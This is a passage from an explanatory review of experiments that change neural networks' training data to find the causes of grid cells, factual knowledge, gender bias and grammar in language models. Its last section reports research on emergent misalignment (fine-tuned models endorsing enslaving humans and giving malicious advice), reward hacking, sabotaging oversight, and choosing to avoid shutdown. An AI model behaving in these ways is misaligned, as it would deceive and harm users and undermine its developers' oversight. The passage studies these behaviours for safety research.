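where $w(s)$ is the weight that each combination gets. To show that grid cells *can* emerge, it is enough to find one $s$ with $p(s)$ above zero. To show that they *tend* to emerge, $P$ has to be high for any reasonable choice of weights. A third claim lies between these two, that they emerge if some added condition holds, which means that $p(s)$ is high within a certain region and low outside it.

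Suppose grids appear in 60% of runs inside a narrow band of settings and never outside it, and 2% of the runs in a sweep fall inside the band. Teams could then truthfully report either that grids appear in 60% of networks under the right conditions or that they appear in 1.2% of all networks in the sweep.

Cueva and Wei showed that grid-like units can emerge in trained networks, at least square ones. The phrase "a generic network trained to path integrate" implies that such networks tend to develop these units, and the 2022 sweep is strong evidence against that. Sorscher and colleagues make the best case for the narrower claim that grids emerge under certain conditions. They make this kind of claim in their 2023 summary, writing that hexagonal grids arise "under simple biologically plausible constraints", but one of the highlights at the front mentions path integration and nonnegative firing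 without the shape of the training target. Even the narrower claim is only partly secure, because Schaeffer and colleagues found settings where grids were predicted but most runs had none.

A sweep tests robustness well, but its percentages depend on which settings the researchers included. Four architectures, four activity functions, three optimisers and five kinds of target already give 240 combinations, even with one width and one seed each. Schaeffer and colleagues could not cover the whole space, so they concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before. Their low success rate is therefore stronger evidence that grids are not robust, but it does not estimate the rate for path-integrating networks in general.

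Rarity alone does not refute the conditional claim either, because a brain's particular wiring and constraints might fall inside the narrow band. In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) checked biological data for a surround like the one in the targets and for a population of place cells that covers space uniformly, both of which the theory needs. They concluded that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in the networks. The evidence is weaker against the version in which the dip belongs to the inputs, since a cell's firing doesn't directly reveal the inhibition it receives.

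### How a setting comes to carry the explanation

If researchers try many settings and stop when grid cells appear, their knowledge of real grid cells has become part of the training procedure, even though it isn't in the objective. Schaeffer and colleagues describe this as researchers using grid cells as part of their own loss function. Researchers can do this in good faith, since it is reasonable to suspect a mistake and keep adjusting when a network produces a square pattern, and to publish once it produces a hexagonal one.

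The hearing studies also tried hundreds of architectures, but they kept the ones that did best on the task and then tested whether those behaved like people. Because the networks were not chosen for behaving like people, the test could have come out either way. For the navigation networks, task performance gave no reason to prefer the settings that produced grids, because networks with and without grids located the animal about equally well.

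A sweep can show which settings help explain a property. If grids disappear with a different optimiser but the network navigates just as well, then learning to navigate doesn't fully explain them. Here the shape of the target mattered most, so anyone who wants to explain grid cells as a result of learning to navigate also has to explain why the brain would have such a target.

### What later work requires for grids

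Several groups have since tried to obtain grid cells without the specially shaped target. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) constrains how velocity enters the network, so that the network's activity changes in proportion to the distance the animal moves, whatever the direction. This constraint was crucial for hexagonal grids across several types of network.

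Fiete's group dropped the position targets. They trained networks to path integrate while keeping the activity patterns for different places well separated, so that the network could represent many positions without confusing them. These networks developed several modules, which the earlier ones had not. But the researchers who chose this objective already believed that real grid cells are good at keeping many positions distinct, so it also needs testing across settings that nobody chose with grid cells in mind.

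*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026) reviews theories about what grid cells are for and gives path integration a more specific role. An objective that only rewards efficient coding of position can produce hexagonal cells, but their lattices point in different directions. Adding path integration aligns the lattices, as in a real module. This retraining comparison explains why grid cells align, but not why they exist. Most such models still produce a single module. According to the review, several modules appear only when path integration is combined with a nonlinear objective for coding position.

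A peer reviewer of *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* asked for a clearer distinction between two uses of these models. If researchers fix the biological constraints from independent evidence and grid cells appear when they train for path integration, the result supports path integration as the function of grid cells. If they already know the function, they can vary the constraints to find out which ones are needed for grid cells to appear. According to the reviewer, critics of the Stanford work object that it tried to do both at once. If the constraints can be adjusted, almost any function might produce grid cells under some of them.

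## Which training text makes a language model know a fact or show a bias?

In the navigation studies, researchers changed a network's targets and settings, but with language models they more often change the training text. A model that completes "The capital city of France is" with "Paris" learned the answer from its training data, which may run to billions of documents, many of which mention both Paris and France. Some state the fact outright, while others, such as hotel reviews, may mention both places without saying that Paris is the capital. Models do better on facts that more documents mention, but this correlation doesn't show that those documents are the cause. To find out whether particular documents matter, researchers have to change them and train the model again.

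Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, set out a general recipe for doing this. It requires a model with saved checkpoints and the exact training text in its original order. They used OLMo 2, an open family of language models that offers both, in versions with one billion and seven billion weights. The recipe has three stages:

1. Choose test items on which the model shows the behaviour at a known point in training. To study how a model learns facts, Nadkarni and colleagues chose facts that it answered correctly for the first time at one checkpoint and kept answering correctly at later ones. This makes it less likely that they picked lucky guesses.
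2. Find the documents related to those items in the text that the model read just before that checkpoint.
3. Modify those documents, go back to the previous checkpoint, and repeat that stretch of training.

The repeated run also reloads the optimiser state, a running record of recent adjustments that the training procedure uses to set the size of its next steps. It follows the same learning-rate schedule and uses the other documents in the same order. The edited and unedited networks therefore have the same training history up to the edit.

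Nadkarni and colleagues got different results when they repeated the same stretch of training on identical text, which they attribute to the way training is split across graphics chips. For their question-answering tests, they picked questions that the model answered correctly at a given checkpoint. When they retrained it over the same text without any edits, it answered only 78% to 90% of those questions correctly. If they had compared an edited run with the original one, they would have blamed the edit for a drop of 10 to 22 percentage points that it did not cause. They therefore ran the unedited version as many times as the edited ones, three or five times each, and compared the averages.

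These repeats all start from the same checkpoint, so each model size is only one case for a claim about OLMo's training recipe in general.

### Facts and the documents that mention them

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) took questions from trivia tests and counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer. For the question of where Dante was born, these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered 25% of the questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about ten thousand. People who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder.

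To test whether the documents were the cause, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on C4, a large collection of web text. They then grouped questions by how many documents matched them, sampled 100 from each group, deleted every document that matched a sampled question, and trained a second model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many matching documents. It hardly changed on questions that had few, which both models mostly got wrong.

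The deletions removed about 30% of C4, however, so the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues tried to account for this by looking only at questions whose documents they had deleted, but a generally weaker model would do worse on those questions too. Comparing the two models on similar questions whose documents had stayed in the training set would have shown how much of the drop came from general weakness.

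Nadkarni and colleagues removed much less. They used simple facts that link two terms, such as Ottawa and Canada, and that OLMo 2 learned during a short stretch of early training (500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger). They replaced each document in that stretch that mentioned both terms of a fact with an unrelated document, almost always of exactly the same length. This changed 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents, depending on the model and the stretch.

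Accuracy on the chosen facts dropped in every case, but it stayed 30.7 to 66.5 points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for that type of question. Documents that mention both terms therefore help the model learn a fact, but they are not the only source. The model may have learned part of the fact from earlier text, or connected the two terms through a third. The search also looked for exact names, so a page about Paris that said "the French capital" and never "France" would have stayed in the training text.

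The researchers then replaced every document that mentioned *either* term. Accuracy fell to the baseline, so the model learned none of the facts. But this edit changed 17.3% to 43.7% of the documents, which made up 28% to 53% of the text, and it removed articles about French cheese as well as the French capital. Accuracy on all the other facts in the test barely changed, which suggests that the edit did not damage the model in general. This control is weaker than it looks, because the model had not yet learned some of those other facts, and its accuracy on them could hardly fall.

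Nadkarni and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They took facts that the model would learn in the next stretch of training and moved the documents that mentioned both terms to an earlier point. Accuracy on those facts rose well above the baseline sooner than it otherwise would have. It did not reach 100%, although the model had learned all of them by the next checkpoint in the original run. Adding documents speeds up learning and removing them slows it down, so it is hard to attribute either effect to an accident of the editing.

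The researchers also replaced the matching documents with documents expressing the same kind of relation between different things, such as the capital of another country. Accuracy fell about as much as when they used unrelated documents, so the model needed text about this particular pair, and sentences about other capitals were not a substitute.

### Questions with no obvious pair of terms

Many questions cannot be reduced to two names. One test question is what you increase when you squeeze an air-filled party balloon, and the answer is its density. Thousands of documents about balloons don't help answer it, and a document that does might not mention balloons.

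For such questions, Nadkarni and colleagues used two search methods. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the question and its answer, giving rare words more weight. Dense Passage Retriever (DPR) uses trained networks to turn questions and documents into lists of numbers, and ranks documents by how similar the lists are. For each question, they replaced the 1,000 highest-scoring documents. The questions came from three multiple-choice tests: MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and the science tests OpenBookQA and SciQ. The table gives accuracy on the chosen questions, averaged over three runs. Always choosing the most common answer would score between 25% and 28%.

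| Test | Model | Unedited text | BM25 documents replaced | DPR documents replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1B | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% |
| MMLU | 7B | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 1B | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% |
| OpenBookQA | 7B | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% |
| SciQ | 1B | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% |
| SciQ | 7B | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% |

Every replacement lowered the average, and keyword search (BM25) had a larger effect than DPR in all six cases. This may be because it finds better documents. When the researchers had GPT-5 judge a sample of the matches, it rated more of the BM25 documents as relevant. But the BM25 edits also changed more text every time, which may explain some of the difference. For SciQ and the smaller model, they changed 18.9% of the text, compared with 10.3% for the DPR edits.

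GPT-5 also rated only 9.8% to 61.3% of the matched documents, depending on the test and the search method, as containing enough information to answer the question, although more were on the right topic. Its ratings agreed only moderately with a human annotator's (a kappa of 0.54). If so many of the replaced documents lacked the answer, others that contained it probably stayed in the training data, which would help explain why accuracy stayed above the baseline.

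All of these edits cover a short stretch near the start of training. A fact that the model missed because its documents were removed could still appear in the next stretch, as most common facts would. The experiments therefore show which text affects when the model learns a fact, not which text the finished model depends on. Nadkarni and colleagues say that the same method could cover a whole training run with enough computing power.

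### Swapping "he" and "she"

Sellam and colleagues had reduced gender bias in BERT by training it further on text with swapped pronouns. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) made a similar change to the text used near the end of the original training. They took Pythia models of four sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and repeated the last 7% of training from a saved checkpoint, using the same text in the same order but replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones. For the model with 1.4 billion weights, they also repeated the last 21% this way.

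They measured bias on WinoBias, a test of sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", where the model has to work out whom the pronoun refers to. Models of every size made the stereotyped choice less often, and the largest came to prefer the anti-stereotypical one. Bias also fell at every size on CrowS-Pairs, which compares the probabilities a model gives to a stereotyping sentence and a less stereotyping version of it. The fall was clearest in the larger models, which had started out more biased. The models got only slightly worse at predicting text.

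Changing only one kind of word in the last 7% of training was enough to shift the result. This is strong evidence that the pronouns in the training text affect the score, but weaker evidence about how they do so. The model may learn from sentences about male engineers that engineers are men. Or it may learn how common "he" and "she" are overall, so that a text full of "she" makes it more willing to choose "she" for any job. Swapping pronouns in one direction throughout the text changes both the pronouns used for each job and how common each pronoun is overall.

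Nadkarni and colleagues used a narrower edit. They picked sentence pairs in which OLMo 2 was right when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and wrong when it did not. They then changed pronouns only in documents that mentioned those professions. In one run they shifted the text towards feminine pronouns for jobs held mostly by men, and in another towards masculine pronouns for jobs held mostly by women. They used software to work out whether "his" should become "her" or "hers". Bias fell in both runs and in both model sizes. The smaller model was more biased at the start, and its bias fell further.

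Because the swap worked in both directions, a general preference for one pronoun can't be the whole explanation. However, the pronoun only had to appear in the same document as the job, not refer to the person who held it, so the experiment does not show that the model learns from who is described as doing what. The samples are also small, with only 29 sentence pairs biased towards men and 18 biased towards women for the larger model.

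### Grammar that a model has rarely or never seen

Linguists are especially interested in removing text, because many have argued that people know rules of grammar they could not have learned from the sentences they heard. A researcher cannot control everything a child hears, but can remove a construction from a model's training data and see whether the model still learns it.

Work on grammar also produced one of the earliest controlled edits of this kind. In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) asked whether BERT had learned the rule that singular subjects take singular verbs. BERT mostly chose the right verb form, even for subject-verb pairs it had never seen, but it made more mistakes on verb forms that were rare or less common than their singular or plural counterpart. "Combat", for example, appears 102 times as often as "combats"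 in the training text, partly because it is also a noun. Rare forms also tend to be less common than their counterparts in ordinary text, so Wei and colleagues could not separate the two effects by counting.

The researchers chose 60 verbs, deleted every sentence that contained them from the training text, and put back a fixed number. In one series of nine networks, each verb appeared equally often in the singular and the plural, between 1 and 10,000 times in each form. The networks made fewer mistakes with every increase in frequency. There was only one network per frequency, but if frequency made no difference, nine networks would fall into that order by chance only once in about 363,000 attempts. In another series, the researchers fixed the number of examples of one form and varied the number of the other. Mistakes on the fixed form increased as the other form became more common.

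Probes of the networks suggested that the two effects have different causes. When a verb was rare, the probe often could not tell whether it was singular or plural, and these failures accounted for most of the mistakes. When a verb was merely outnumbered by its other form, the probe could tell, but the network still tended to choose the more common form. So BERT may fail because it has not learned whether a verb is singular or plural, or because it has learned this but still favors the more common form.

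Wei and colleagues changed how often a model saw particular words. Other researchers remove a construction altogether. In Patil and colleagues' method, Filtered Corpus Training, which *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) also describes, researchers might delete every sentence whose subject contains a prepositional phrase, such as "the keys to the cabinet are here", and then test the model on such sentences. Removing the constructions had little effect on the models' judgements of grammar, so the models must learn them partly from indirect evidence. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) distinguishes direct evidence, which is the construction itself, from indirect evidence, which is other text from which a learner has to infer that the construction is allowed.

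Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, tried to identify the indirect evidence for one odd English construction, in which the article "a" goes with a plural noun, as in "a beautiful five days". They found only 2,448 examples in a training set of 100 million words, about 0.02% of the utterances. To pass a test item, a model had to prefer the correct phrase to four damaged versions, such as "a five beautiful days", so guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time.

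Models trained on the full text passed 70% of the items, and models trained without any of the 2,448 examples passed 47%. The result might still depend on examples that the search had missed. To test this, Misra and Mahowald assumed that it had missed 300, far more than their checks suggested. They replaced 300 of the examples with phrases in an ungrammatical order, to see whether so few could teach a model a construction. Their conclusions did not change. Models that saw all 2,448 examples in one such order, as in "ninety whopping a pages", passed only 37% of the items testing that order. Patterns in English seem to support the real construction but not the invented one.

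Misra and Mahowald then removed constructions that might be the source of that support. One was the use of a plural amount as a singular, as in "a few days is all we need". Training without such sentences made unseen phrases like "a beautiful five days" 36.5% less likely on average, while removing the same amount of other text had almost no effect. They also refilled the training set after each removal, so that every model was trained on the same number of words. These two precautions address the weakness in the experiment on trivia questions, where the second model had less text and less training.

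This approach only works if a researcher already has a guess about which text matters. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, looked for the evidence without one. They trained five small models, which differed only in their starting weights, on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. They then used *influence functions* to estimate how much each sentence helped with each of 15 points of grammar. The estimated change in a model's error on a grammar test after leaving out sentence $i$ is

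$$\frac{1}{N}\, q^{\top} H^{-1} g_i,$$

where $N$ is the number of training sentences, $g_i$ is the sensitivity of the error on sentence $i$ to each weight, $q$ is the same for the grammar test, and $H$ describes how the training error curves around the finished weights. The number is large if the change in weights that helps the model to predict the sentence also helps it with the grammar.

Nobody can compute $H$ exactly for a network of this size, and the formula assumes a simpler kind of model, so Dai and colleagues treated the scores as guesses and tested them by retraining. For each point of grammar, they set aside the direct examples and removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences among the rest, about 2.5% of the text. They then retrained from the same starting weights, with the remaining sentences in the same order. As a control, they removed 60,000 random sentences with similar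 lengths and word frequencies. Removing the high-scoring sentences lowered accuracy more than the control did for all 15 points of grammar and in all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 points, with a median of about 12. The effect was also specific, since removing the sentences chosen for a different point of grammar lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points.

Some of the chosen training sentences have an intuitive connection to the test. One grammar test uses sentences such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves", where "themselves" must match "adults" and not the nearer "Victoria". A highly ranked training sentence for this test was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves". It has the pronoun and a plural subject but lacks the clause in between that makes the test hard. Overall, the chosen sentences shared parts of the tested structure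 at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences.

Dai and colleagues also found that removing 60,000 indirect examples did more harm than removing 60,000 direct ones, in the five cases with enough direct examples to compare. But they removed the highest-scoring indirect examples and a random sample of the direct ones. A fair comparison would remove the highest-scoring examples of both kinds. The test sentences also come from templates with a limited vocabulary. The researchers chose the evidence and tested the models with different sentences from the same templates, so some of the chosen text may help with the templates more than with the grammar. This is most likely for the points of grammar that the models had barely learned, where the losses were generally largest.

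Models do not learn every grammatical construction when direct examples of it are removed from the training text. Dai and colleagues cite several studies that found limits, including *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, which found only weak generalisation. Whether a model needs direct examples seems to depend on the construction, and probably also on how much related text the training set contains.

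### Small edits and large removals

These experiments change very different amounts of text. Nadkarni and colleagues altered between 0.4% and 0.7% of the text in one stretch of training when they swapped pronouns, and up to 53% when they removed every mention of a term. The size of the edit affects which results are worth trusting.

When a small edit to the training text changes a model's behaviour, the edit is probably the cause, because almost everything else is the same. This makes the pronoun swaps convincing. If bias had stayed the same, the experiment would have shown much less, because the edit might just have been too small. The model had already read a lot of unedited text, and the swaps covered only 150 or 500 steps.

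Large removals, unlike small ones, are more informative when the model keeps a skill than when it loses one. If researchers delete every example of a construction and the model still learns it, the model did not need those examples, which is why the filtered-corpus result is informative. But if a large removal destroys a skill, any of the deleted text could be responsible, and so could the general disruption, since removing so much text also changes how common other words and topics are. Of the three results on facts, the one in which OLMo 2 learned nothing after losing every mention of a term has the largest effect but is the least specific about the cause.

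The result of a large removal also depends on how thorough the search was. If the model stays accurate after the removal, it may have generalised, or the search may have missed some of the documents. Misra and Mahowald could check this because their construction has a fixed form, and a person can recognise every instance. Facts are much harder to search for because people can state the same fact in many ways.

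Researchers can avoid some of these problems by running a series of edits of increasing size, as Wei and colleagues did with verbs. Their networks needed between 10 and 100 examples of a verb before they could reliably tell its singular from its plural. A similar series for facts could first remove the documents that state the fact outright, then also those that mention both of its terms, and then those that mention either one. At each step, a control run would leave out the same amount of unrelated text. The point at which accuracy falls to the baseline, while the control's accuracy stays above it, would show much more precisely what kind of text the model learns facts from.

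## Can changes to the training data explain why a model behaves badly?

Researchers who edited documents about capital cities or swapped pronouns knew roughly which text to look for. It is much harder to guess which text would lead a chatbot to recommend crimes or blackmail an engineer. Developers call such a model *misaligned*, meaning it acts against what they and its users intend. To find the cause, researchers have mostly changed the fine-tuning data, which takes little compute, and in a few cases have trained models from scratch.

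### Insecure code and two controls

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Afterwards the model also misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. It said humans should be enslaved and gave malicious advice. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

The team also trained models on two control datasets, one with secure code and one with insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Neither dataset produced the effect, according to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

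The secure-code control tests whether fine-tuning on code in general causes the bad behavior. Any further training might weaken a model's earlier safety training, and training on thousands of programming answers might make it respond oddly to a question about philosophy. If either were the cause, fine-tuning on secure code should have caused the same bad behavior.

The educational control suggests that insecure code alone is not enough to make the model behave badly, because training on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes did not have that effect. In the original data, the assistant gives users insecure code without warning them, whereas in the educational version it does what they asked. The cause therefore seems to be what the answer implies about the assistant.

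Later work found that some models trained on the educational control had learned the wider trait after all, but showed it mainly when a prompt resembled the training data. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on the educational version still write insecure code about as often as the others. Adding the line "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" to the model's instructions brought back some misalignment, although the original model showed none with the same line. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) repeated the experiment and found misaligned answers 0.6% of the time in the standard test and 7.3% of the time with an educational prompt. The rate was above 20% on questions about gender roles and about ruling the world.

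*Conditional misalignment* also varied which model wrote the training answers. The 7.3% came from models trained on answers by Claude, Anthropic's model. When GPT-4.1, the model being trained, had written the answers, the rate with the educational prompt was 0.05%. Without the educational framing, insecure code from either source caused broad misalignment. So how well the framing prevents misalignment depends on which model wrote the answers, which neither of the original controls varied.

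### What else produces the effect

If insecure code causes misalignment through the character it implies the assistant has, other kinds of bad answer should cause it too. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o write correct and incorrect advice in eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on each dataset with three seeds. All the incorrect datasets made the model broadly misaligned, and the correct ones did not. Bad advice had a larger effect than insecure code, a difference the team attributes to how it generated the data.

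Wang and colleagues also repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so the misalignment can't be only a loss of safety training. In another experiment, they used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for inaccurate answers. The model was given no bad answers to copy, only a score for each answer it produced, and it still became broadly misaligned in several areas. A score carries very little information, so the team suspects that training draws on something the model already contains.

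Wang and colleagues propose that a language model learns many characters from its original training text, some of them unpleasant. In their account, fine-tuning on bad advice makes a character who would give such advice more active, and the model also takes on that character's other behaviour. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found a feature that responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Increasing the feature's activation made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and decreasing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

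The effect appears more reliably in some models than in others. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared fine-tuning on secure and insecure code in two GPT and two Qwen models, and alignment fell in all four after fine-tuning on insecure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested models from four families, with between 4 billion and 671 billion weights, using two seeds each, and counts the effect as consistent only if it is significant with both seeds. Models that started out better aligned deteriorated more, but they also had more room to deteriorate.

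### Villains in the training text

If the misaligned character comes from the original training text, researchers should be able to find that text and use it to produce the effect. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried this with four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They first fine-tuned each model separately on harmful and harmless answers about medicine, law and security. After training on the harmful answers, between 17% and 35% of the models' answers were misaligned, compared with at most one in 240 after training on the harmless ones.

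They then picked out features that caused misalignment when turned up, and searched a million web documents for those that activated these features most strongly. The search returned descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. For three of the features, they turned 1,000 of the best-matching documents into training pairs by generating a suitable request for each. In one version, the document itself was the answer, cleaned of web clutter. In another, GPT-4o-mini used the document only as inspiration for a new request and answer. The results for Gemma 3, the largest of the models, at the same learning rate were:

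| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice written by a model | 35.0% |
| Human-written villain documents, cleaned | 4.6% |
| New pairs inspired by the villain documents | 10.4% |
| New pairs inspired by random documents | 4.0% |

Training on the villain documents did not clearly produce the effect, because about a third of that model's answers were incoherent. Training on question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote from those documents did produce it, and more than training on pairs based on random documents. So the subject matter contributes something, but it has to come in a suitable form. Vetter and colleagues can't say whether what matters is the question-and-answer structure or the way a language model writes. GPT-4o-mini may also have made the material more harmful. Separating these possibilities would require human-written answers on the same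 themes.

All the runs used the same seed, so they can't show how much the rates would change with a different one. The search also doesn't show that villain stories gave the models these characters in the first place. The models' own training text is secret, so the team searched a public collection of web text instead. Testing this directly would require removing such stories and training again from scratch, which was beyond the team's budget.

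### Taking a subject out of the training text

A few groups have trained models from scratch to study traits that matter for safety. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would lack hazardous biological knowledge if its training text left the subject out. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For the filtered models, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the main training text. They repeated some of the remaining text so that every model read the same amount.

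O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with a public multiple-choice test of related but harmless biology. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on this test, while guessing should score 25%, so they dropped questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also used a version in which the model rates each answer separately. The models trained on filtered data scored no better than chance on that version. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general abilities.

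A low score could mean that a model never learned something, or that it learned it but does not show it. To tell which, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 300 million tokens about the filtered subject and measured how quickly they acquired the knowledge. The filtered models resisted learning it for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Even fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text undid the suppression, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the subject. This is good evidence that the knowledge was not simply hidden in the filtered models.

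The filtering experiment is weaker evidence about which documents the knowledge came from. For the last part of training, the team also tried a more careful filter, using a trained classifier to review the documents that the blocklist flagged. The classifier approved nearly half of them, so the blocklist removes a lot of text outside the target subject. Filtering also affects only what a model remembers. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage that contained the answer, the models used it well.

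Filtering the training data works less well for preventing bad behaviour than for removing precise knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other teams that filtered out toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers. They suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small share of documents, and that a model cannot rebuild it without them. They also suggest that a tendency such as rudeness needs no precise knowledge, and that a model may have to recognise bad behaviour to avoid it. This explanation is a guess made after seeing the results, but experiments on how training text portrays AI give it some support.

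### Stories about AI

Training text contains a lot about AI, including film plots in which computers turn on their makers and research papers that warn of deceptive systems. A model that learns from this text how an AI assistant behaves could come to behave in the same way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models from scratch, all with the same architecture and size as those in *Deep Ignorance*. One was trained on ordinary text, and another on text from which a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, such as news articles, lectures and stories, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

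The researchers then put each model in the role of an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it. The synthetic documents covered one set of scenarios but not a second, held-out set. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned action.

| Training text | Scenarios covered by the documents | Held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
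| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The last two models give the most informative comparison because they were trained on the same amount of synthetic text about the same kinds of dilemma, and only the AI's choice differed. Good examples had a large effect that carried over to new scenarios, while bad examples had a small effect that did not carry over. The experiment therefore gives only modest support to the fear that alarming stories make models dangerous. The filtered model is the best evidence for that fear, but filtering removed all kinds of AI discussion, including neutral text, and may have made the model worse at interpreting the scenarios.

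Next, all four models went through the same *post-training*, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on the bad examples also ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one, perhaps because post-training corrects a tendency more easily when the model has already learned to represent it clearly.

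The timing of the good examples had a fairly small effect. When Tice and colleagues added them only in the last 1% of training before post-training, the finished model chose badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they added them throughout training. The late version used about a tenth as many synthetic documents. However, the good examples did not protect a model against emergent misalignment.

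Tice and colleagues trained only one model per recipe because, they say, they lacked the resources for more seeds. Their error bars come from eight wordings of the questions. The choice of seed is unlikely to explain a 36-point gap, but it could easily explain the 6-point rise from bad examples. The test also measures only which of two described actions a model prefers, and these models are too weak for anyone to observe them acting.

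Emergent misalignment is much easier to reverse than the effects of these changes to the original training text. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned from training on insecure code. Fine-tuning it on about 120 examples of secure code lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. Fine-tuning it on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, lowered the score to 0.5%.

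### Learning to cheat

Deployed models are not usually trained on thousands of deliberately harmful answers. But during reinforcement learning they can learn *reward hacking*, which means earning a reward without doing the task, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat in this way can lead to broader misalignment. Tice and colleagues cite the work as evidence that emergent misalignment can occur in realistic training.

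The Anthropic team also found that changing the instruction during training changes what the model generalises. *Inoculation Prompting* studies this method, in which researchers add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour during training and remove it afterwards. If a model cheats because its instructions allow cheating, the cheating is weak evidence about its character, as is writing insecure code for a class. The model misbehaves during training with or without the instruction, so a difference in what generalises must come from the meaning the instruction gives the behaviour. But the results with the educational prompt suggest also testing the model on requests that resemble the instruction, since these may still trigger misbehaviour in a model that looks well behaved without it.

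Training a model to cheat does not always lead to such broad misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, and it scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, though it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, and the toxic-character feature became more active. Their main test counts only malicious intent and illegal or unethical advice, so a model that lies about its work would not count as misaligned. Whether cheating "causes misalignment" therefore depends partly on which behaviours the researchers count as misalignment.

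### When developers investigate their own models

The company that trains a model has the model's data, rewards and checkpoints, so it is in the best position to find out why the model misbehaves. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why several generations of the company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. This harmless habit was concentrated among users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI then audited the reward it had used to train this personality and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward tended to score answers that mentioned these creatures higher than answers that didn't.

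The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, so OpenAI tracked mentions of the creatures over training with and without the Nerdy instructions. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both, which suggests that the habit had spread beyond that personality. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned goblins even more than its predecessor. The reward is a very plausible explanation, but OpenAI does not report testing it by repeating the same stage of training with and without the reward.

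Researchers at OpenAI used a retraining contrast to measure how far a model seeks reward. They took checkpoints from a training run of o3, a reasoning model, and made two copies of each. One copy read documents in which the grader of its work prefers some feature of coding style, call it $f$, and another authority prefers the opposite. The other copy read documents with the preferences swapped. The measure is

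$$\text{gap} = r_f(\text{grader prefers } f) - r_f(\text{grader prefers the opposite}),$$

where $r_f$ is how often a copy's output shows the feature and not its opposite. If the first copy uses the feature 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap is 0.30. A model that simply likes the feature would use it equally often in both copies and score zero. The gap grew in the grader's favour over the run, which had no safety training. This dates the change to a stretch of training, but it doesn't identify the tasks responsible.

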